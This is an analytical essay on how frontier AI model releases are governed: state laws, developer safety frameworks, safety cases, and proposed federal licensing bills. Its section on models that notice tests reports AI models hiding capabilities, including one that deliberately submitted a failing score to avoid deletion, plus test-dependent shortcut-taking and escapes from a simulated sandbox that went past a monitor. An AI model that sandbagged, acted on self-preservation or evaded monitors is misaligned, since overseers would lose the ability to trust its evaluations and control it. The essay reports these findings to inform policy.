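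This was still not a licence, because no official had to approve a release. The state's attorney general would have had to go to court and prove that the risk was unreasonable. If a court had held that any chance of disaster above 1% was unreasonable, the attorney general would have had to show only that the chance probably exceeded 1%, not that a disaster was likely. But if credible experts had disagreed about the chance and the judge could not choose between them, the developer would have won.

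An earlier draft of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, and they faced prosecution for perjury if they lied. American law also uses the term "reasonable assurance" for reactors and medical devices. In August 2024 Wiener replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care", dropped the perjury provision and gave up a planned new agency. Anthropic had proposed several of the changes. The new standard focused on the developer's conduct rather than the model. A developer that had tested carefully but still could not tell whether its model was safe might have met this standard, though it would have failed the earlier one.

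Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive companies out of the state. Developers of open models feared they would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. Wiener replied that the bill only required large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised.

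California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

SB 53 does not ban releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law: companies know most about their models, rules written too early may lock in the wrong methods, and waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets developers choose their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. This is a sensible way to learn about the risks, but it gives the state no power to postpone a release.

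The law covers developers' internal use of frontier models, whereas it is unclear whether the European rules do. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

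Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as already compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or agreed to safety tests with the federal government. Some industry groups opposed even this law, mainly because they wanted one national rule. Federal bills could still override SB 53.

### New York: a ban that did not survive

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill forbade large developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill with text from California's law. She signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and the amendments followed in 2026.

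| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

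The sponsors kept the short deadline for reports and gained a new state office to oversee the law, but lost the ban and nine-tenths of the maximum penalty. A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model, so the final law relies mostly on publicity.

The industry's campaign continued after the signing. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Ziosi notes that Illinois has also followed California's model.

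California can fine a large developer for releasing a model that the developer's own safety framework rules out. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

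## Developers' own tests for releasing a model

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. Where no official has to approve a release, the framework is the main check on releases. Like a licensing law, it needs a default for when test results are inconclusive.

### Ruling a danger in or out

In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The company adds the safeguards once tests show that the model has the capability if the threshold is "rule in", or unless tests show that the model lacks it if the threshold is "rule out".

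Suppose the company requires 90% confidence before it accepts either conclusion, and its tests leave it 60% confident that the model has the capability. It would release the model with ordinary safeguards under the first rule and with the stronger ones under the second.

A company that adds unnecessary safeguards can still sell its model, though it pays for extra security and its filters block some harmless questions. If leaving out safeguards that a model needs is 50 times as bad as adding ones it does not, then under the threshold formula the company should add them whenever the chance of the capability is above 1/51, or about 2%. That is a good argument for ruling out, provided the company has the safeguards ready. If it does not, the rule delays the release, and requiring safeguards the model does not need costs much more.

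### Claude Opus 4 and the later thresholds

Anthropic applied a rule-out threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected model weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, the company had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if staff had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. Staff had not determined this for Opus 4, so Anthropic released it under ASL-3.

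Oklo was refused a reactor licence because information was missing, but Anthropic was able to release Opus 4 with more protection because it had prepared. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, because it expected that later models might. One safeguard was a restriction on outbound network traffic, which TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* describes as a way to detect and prevent theft of the weights. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger before starting, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its own policy.

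By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held this judgement "with some uncertainty". It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

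Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to ask whether the model was *sufficiently far* below the higher threshold, not just below it. If the company was uncertain which side of CB-2 the model was on, that rule would have called for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. In the biological exercises, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but objected that nobody knew how high a number would have changed it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and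 Mythos 5.2*). Outsiders can check Anthropic's data, but they cannot check its decision without knowing that number.

Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. Days earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was making research and development at the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast.

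### Safety cases

Some developers now set out their reasons for a release in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Public release of this model will not make it meaningfully easier for a novice to produce a known pathogen. |
| Argument | The model knows enough to help, but a filter blocks nearly all dangerous answers, and staff ban users who keep trying. |
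| Evidence | Specialists spent 2,000 hours attacking the filter and found no method that worked across topics. |
| Rebuttal | The specialists attacked only the public website. Some people reach the model by a route that has no filter. |

The rebuttal shows only that the evidence covers less than the claim, not that the model is dangerous. The company can answer it by extending the filter, testing the other route or narrowing the claim.

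Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The harm was probably limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but a reviewer who had relied on the filters being on would have been wrong throughout that period.

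Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document with that disclosure, is itself close to a safety case. Its section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) has eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. The third claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four weaker arguments support it:

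- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training deliberately designed to cause trouble suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these models actually received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment tests make it unlikely.

Whether these arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each argument alone would reduce the probability to 30%. Four independent arguments would reduce it to about 3%. If all four rest on the same observation, that the models behaved well when people were watching, the probability stays at 30%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. This could weaken several of the arguments at once.

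Someone must also judge whether a safety case is adequate. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level may go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Anthropic also makes the decision itself. Outsiders contribute evidence, but they have little power to block a release when the company can leave them out. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view of how far the model could automate research, but Anthropic did not submit the model to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This was the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

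Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They can check whether safeguards work as the company describes, and such checks might have exposed the contractor gap sooner.

### Models that notice tests

Behavioural tests are good evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

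If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate. If the model recognises 80% of the trials as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 600 are informative, and the limit rises to 0.5%. The tester cannot tell which 600 these are, because the model rarely reveals what it has recognised. If it recognised 96% of the trials, only 120 would be informative, and the limit would be 2.5%.

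In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that summarised an AISI report of 2 December. This is weaker than recognising an evaluation, since a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it. It can also consider it and behave no differently, and it might wonder about this just as often in ordinary use.

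Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested does change behaviour. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audits using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

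In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a tester who saw only the 7% figure would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without that line by a factor of almost five.

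Test awareness weakens a rule-out threshold more than a rule-in one. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability whether or not it knows it is being tested, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or be hiding it. IAPS describes a model that worked out every correct answer and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. To rule a capability out, a developer therefore needs evidence that the model was trying. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because its written reasoning may not show that it has noticed the test.

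A developer could rely less on tests before release if it could catch bad behaviour afterwards, but that is getting harder too, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

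### Rewriting the rules under competition

A company can also loosen its framework because of what its rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

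The threshold formula gives the clause some support. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards would do harm of 100, and holding back a safe one would lose a benefit of 5. The company should release only if the chance of danger is below 5/105, or about 5%. If a rival's unprotected model is already available, attackers will use that one anyway, and a second might add harm of only 10. The threshold then rises to 5/15, or about 33%. Nvidia's defenders make the same argument about substitutes to justify selling chips to China. But every developer can use this argument, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard for the others. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

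Google's framework reflects the same concern, noting that one company's security measures benefit society much less unless the rest of the field adopts them. It also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which should give staff time to respond before a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic has revised its policy several times. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Even so, Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed what the levels meant. The announcement still had meaning, because Anthropic could compare Opus 4 with a capability threshold before it had described the matching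 safeguards. But the original promise was meant to ensure that the company designed the next safeguards before it needed them.

The February 2026 revision went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities, but it no longer promised to do so unconditionally on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In return it promised regular risk reports, much as California had given up SB 1047's ban for SB 53's disclosure rules. By August Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, which makes its judgements harder to compare over time.

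In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together.

### Restraint at a cost

Despite competition, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 and offered the public no model of that class until Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that passed some questions to a weaker model and triggered in under 5% of sessions. In August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The cut could reflect a more accurate filter or a more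 lenient one. Anthropic still separates its filtered public model from a restricted one. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply to use Mythos.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the model needed better alignment and security than the company could then provide. Amodei said that the delay would last six weeks or more and that no incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance or run its models to projects such as alignment.

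Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. They think their model slightly understates the effect (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

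The forecasters expected more from another of Amodei's commitments. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The forecasters estimated that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence, but they used the same group's model, so their result is not independent support. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days far too short and compared the plan to barely slowing a car in fog near the Grand Canyon.

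Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. The pretraining delay does seem to be a real sacrifice. Its stated purpose was to make the next model safer and its weights harder to steal, so counting the days it adds before dangerous AI arrives is the wrong way to judge it. In November, Anthropic in effect applied a presumption of denial to itself, and in January it will also decide whether it has met the standard.

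## Proposals for a licensing law and the objections to them

A licensing law would give a public authority, rather than the developer, the final decision on whether to release a model. Researchers have been designing such laws for frontier AI since 2023, but most of the leading bills in Congress would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The bills differ mainly on who could stop a release and who would have to persuade whom.

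### Academic designs

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail for frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards and make developers register and report. For enforcement, they considered a supervisor that could punish violations and, as a stronger option, licences for deploying or even developing a model. They thought such measures could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified as models grew more dangerous.

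In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's security, its plans and its forecasts from smaller models. Requiring approval at this stage partly answers Justice Douglas's worry about the Detroit reactor, because the regulator can refuse a project before the developer has spent most of the money, rather than only afterwards, when the developer seeks approval to deploy.

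Salvador also lists difficulties in running the scheme. Companies might deploy without permission, nobody has specified what makes a model ready, and experiments on models are unreliable. The regulator would also need a way to let harmless models skip the process, and to keep its costs down. Without a clear specification or reliable experiments, the evidence for many applications would be inconclusive, so the regulator would decide them by the default presumption.

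Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubted that drug-style approval suits frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter also led the disputed study of drug approvals near deadlines.) They found four places where the fit is weak:

- **The product.** A drug is a fixed molecule with a stated use. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after approval.
- **The harms.** A drug trial counts outcomes that doctors already know how to measure. For some harms from AI, nobody can list the possibilities, let alone give them probabilities.
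- **The victims.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but harm from an AI model can spread to people who never used it.
- **The companies.** One firm usually answers for a drug, while different firms may train, adapt and host a model.

They left open whether approval could work, but suggested that governments first learn from lighter rules and improve the tests. That advice is reasonable if models improve slowly enough for regulators to learn between generations, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

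### The bills in Congress

A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress to create an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models lapsed. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would have 90 days to begin testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would look for signs of loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to critical infrastructure, among other dangers. Developers would have to take part in order to deploy a model, but could deploy it whatever the results. The bill therefore gives developers a burden of production but no burden of persuasion.

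According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline. Even the 1938 drug law let officials refuse a product before their deadline passed.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party and went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of an earlier draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

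The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a presumption of denial for the outside verifiers who inspect frontier models, but not for the models themselves. A large developer must file a statement with the Commerce Department before developing or deploying a frontier model. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not the model's safety. The largest developers must also hire an outside verifier licensed by Commerce. To get a licence, the verifier must demonstrate its independence from the industry, and Commerce must find its methods adequate.

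Verifiers apply a test close to the threshold formula. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster passes if the chance of the disaster is below 2%. But a failing verdict does not stop a release. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer replies within 14 days. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, although Commerce's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

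To stop a model, the Commerce secretary needs to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds are those of California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
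2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

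If officials do nothing, the model therefore returns to the market. Courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaces it. After that, a judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Commerce lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, so under this bill they could have been imposed and lifted before a judge considered whether the evidence supported them.

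The government would also learn about many dangers it could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that developers would have to report several kinds of incident that had harmed nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights. The secretary could stop the model only if the incident also revealed an imminent catastrophe.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that the department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.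 Another agency would later set much of the standard by deciding which models and incidents the law covers.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court, but that as of September the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Semafor described the bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a stricter one.

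Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). It would have to show that the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk", a phrase quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), of harm above the same thresholds. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

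| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Who must make the case for stopping a model | Standard for stopping it | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Participation in federal tests | Nobody can stop a model over its results | None | No special role |
| FRONTIER Act | A public report and, for large developers, a filing | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, on "adequate evidence" | Deferential review after a final order |
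| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutting the model down | Homeland Security | An emergency, which an agency would define | A company would ordinarily have to sue |
| Reported Senate draft | No approval, but the government may block | Not settled | The model is unsafe | The company challenges the block |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk of one of three disasters | A judge decides before any block |

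### One model under two drafts

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday. Based on test results, outside experts think there is a 30% chance that the model could give a small group the missing steps for making a known pathogen. Nobody has identified an attacker who intends to try.

Under the reported Senate draft, officials could block the model on Friday, and the developer would have to sue. If the judge only has to decide whether officials acted reasonably, a 30% chance that the model has such an ability is probably a good enough reason, and the block would stand. If the government must show that the model more likely than not has the ability, the developer would win, but the model would still have been off the market for the length of the case.

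Under Anthropic's draft, the model goes on sale on Monday unless Commerce has already persuaded a judge to block the release. Commerce cannot show that the model probably has the ability when the chance is only 30%. It could argue that a 30% chance is itself a serious risk, but it would still have to show that the risk is imminent, and it would probably lose because it cannot identify an attacker. If the developer publishes the weights on Monday, a ruling in Commerce's favour three weeks later would achieve very little.

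Commerce might not know it had a case to bring. The draft requires evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but an inconclusive result would not trigger that duty.

Safety advocates attacked the draft on similar grounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic agreed to rewrite the clause on state laws, which it called imprecise. The company has a reason to want a judge involved, since it lost two products in June because of a letter. But its draft removes the government's power to act before going to court, even for a few days. The draft could have kept that power and required officials to go to court soon afterwards.

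### Does a burden on developers amount to a ban?

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and no set of tests can cover every use. Opponents of licensing conclude that a law requiring developers to prove safety would in effect ban every release.

The premise is right, but existing licensing laws do not require that kind of proof. A drug company, for example, has to make its case only for the use on the label. A developer could likewise apply to offer a model only through its own website, with particular filters, and support the application with a safety case. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would need a different and harder argument.

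The conclusion also depends on the standard of proof. A careful developer could often meet a standard of 95% confidence, but nobody could meet one of 99.9999%.

Legislators could instead ask whether a new model adds much to the danger from models already available. That is much easier to test, but small increases in danger could add up from one model to the next, as they can with medical devices. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available to attackers on a certain date, would prevent this.

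Some supporters of a presumption of denial accept that it would work as a ban, at least for a time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. For a system that might escape human control, the loss from a wrongful approval could be so large that the threshold formula would also lead to a ban. Licensing therefore amounts to a ban under some standards and for some systems, but not in general, and critics and supporters would learn more by debating what the threshold should be.

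### Capture and incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Licensing can benefit them by keeping competitors out. When OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency license the most capable AI systems, critics suspected that he wanted protection from smaller rivals.

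The record since then only partly fits that suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI's 2026 blueprint gives its evaluators no power to block anything. If the leading developers expected licensing to protect them, they would have had good reason to keep asking for it. They seem more interested in weakening controls on releases, which is also a form of capture, than in using those controls to protect themselves.

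Congress can reduce the risk to smaller companies by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only for developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A start-up would have to do little more than publish a report.

Capture of the inspectors is harder to prevent. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock, who wrote the commentary on the earlier House draft, thinks evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A ban on fees tied to results does not solve this, because a company can still choose a more lenient evaluator next year. The FRONTIER Act's licences for verifiers are a better answer, though they would shift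 some of the lobbying to the office that grants them.

### Political abuse

A licensing authority can punish a company for its politics, and officials have already used another power this way against an AI developer. A federal judge in California found that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism and not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That ruling did not concern the June export letter, but it makes suspicion of political motives harder to dismiss.

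The default affects how easily officials can retaliate against a company. Under a presumption of denial, an official who wants to hurt the company can leave its application unread or keep asking for more data, and a court will have trouble telling malice from a backlog. Under a presumption of approval, the government has to act to stop a product, and it must at least produce a document that a judge can examine. This is a good argument for pairing any presumption of denial with a firm deadline and a right to a reasoned decision.

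Supporters of a statute reply that the alternative is worse. The White House already influences releases through a framework it has not published, and Conner notes that outsiders cannot tell whether that framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A law could at least require officials to give written reasons and to notify Congress when they use their powers. The FRONTIER Act does both, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the Act's procedure as the only way to restrict a model on these grounds.

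But that protection depends on the grounds officials give. The bill rules out other powers only when an action is based, at least in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. In his June letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick referred to foreign military-intelligence users. A future secretary could send a similar letter, argue that it concerned espionage rather than catastrophe, and leave the company to prove otherwise in court.

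### The First Amendment

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, the Constitution limits where Congress can put the burden of proof.

The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour and held that a censor must either grant a licence quickly or go to court, where the censor bears the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film. The censor can hold the film back only briefly before a judge decides. Anthropic's draft follows much the same pattern. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be open to constitutional challenge, as would a Senate bill that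 left the company to sue. A presumption of denial would also then be unconstitutional, whatever result the threshold formula gave.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to software. It struck down export licensing for encryption programs because source code expresses ideas and the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide again.

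A model's weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. A model's answers look more like speech, and users may have a right to receive them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

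The government would argue that it regulates what a model does, regardless of what it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in parks without following *Freedman*, because the rules did not concern what anyone would say there. The Court still required clear standards and access to a court. A licence that depended on whether a model can break into computers might qualify under that approach, but one that depended on which biological facts it will explain would be more vulnerable, because officials would be judging content. An American court would almost certainly reject tests of a chatbot's political answers like those China uses.

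Congress therefore has a legal reason to put the burden of proof on officials, apart from the question of which error does more harm. The safest design would require testing for dangerous actions, a published standard and a hearing before a judge within days of any refusal.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American licence binds American companies much more tightly than anyone else, so if Washington refuses to license a model, attackers may find a similar one among the weights that Chinese developers publish. This argument about substitutes is familiar from Nvidia's chip sales.

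Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act cover altered versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. They also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer. A stranger who has already downloaded the weights is not acting together with the developer, so the order would hardly affect the copies that matter most.

A refusal can still give people time to prepare before an open model catches up, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview did for software companies in April. How much the delay helps depends on how far behind the open models are and whether anyone uses the time. If open models trail by two weeks and refusing a licence takes two months, the refusal protects nobody. In that case, a licensing law would have to work alongside chip controls and agreements with other governments, or apply only to models well ahead of anything available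 for download.

### Licensing the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate the developer rather than the individual model. It would cover companies based on features such as their spending on AI research. A regulator could then examine how a company secures its weights, runs its tests and makes decisions. The regulator would not have to argue over whether each update counts as a new product, which answers Carpenter and Ezell's difficulty in defining the product. It could also cover models that the company uses only internally.

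The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the idea. Its verifiers assess the developer's safety framework and practices at least every six months, and spending thresholds determine which companies they must examine. But each threshold also requires revenue. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from both the filing and the outside verification, however dangerous its models were. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

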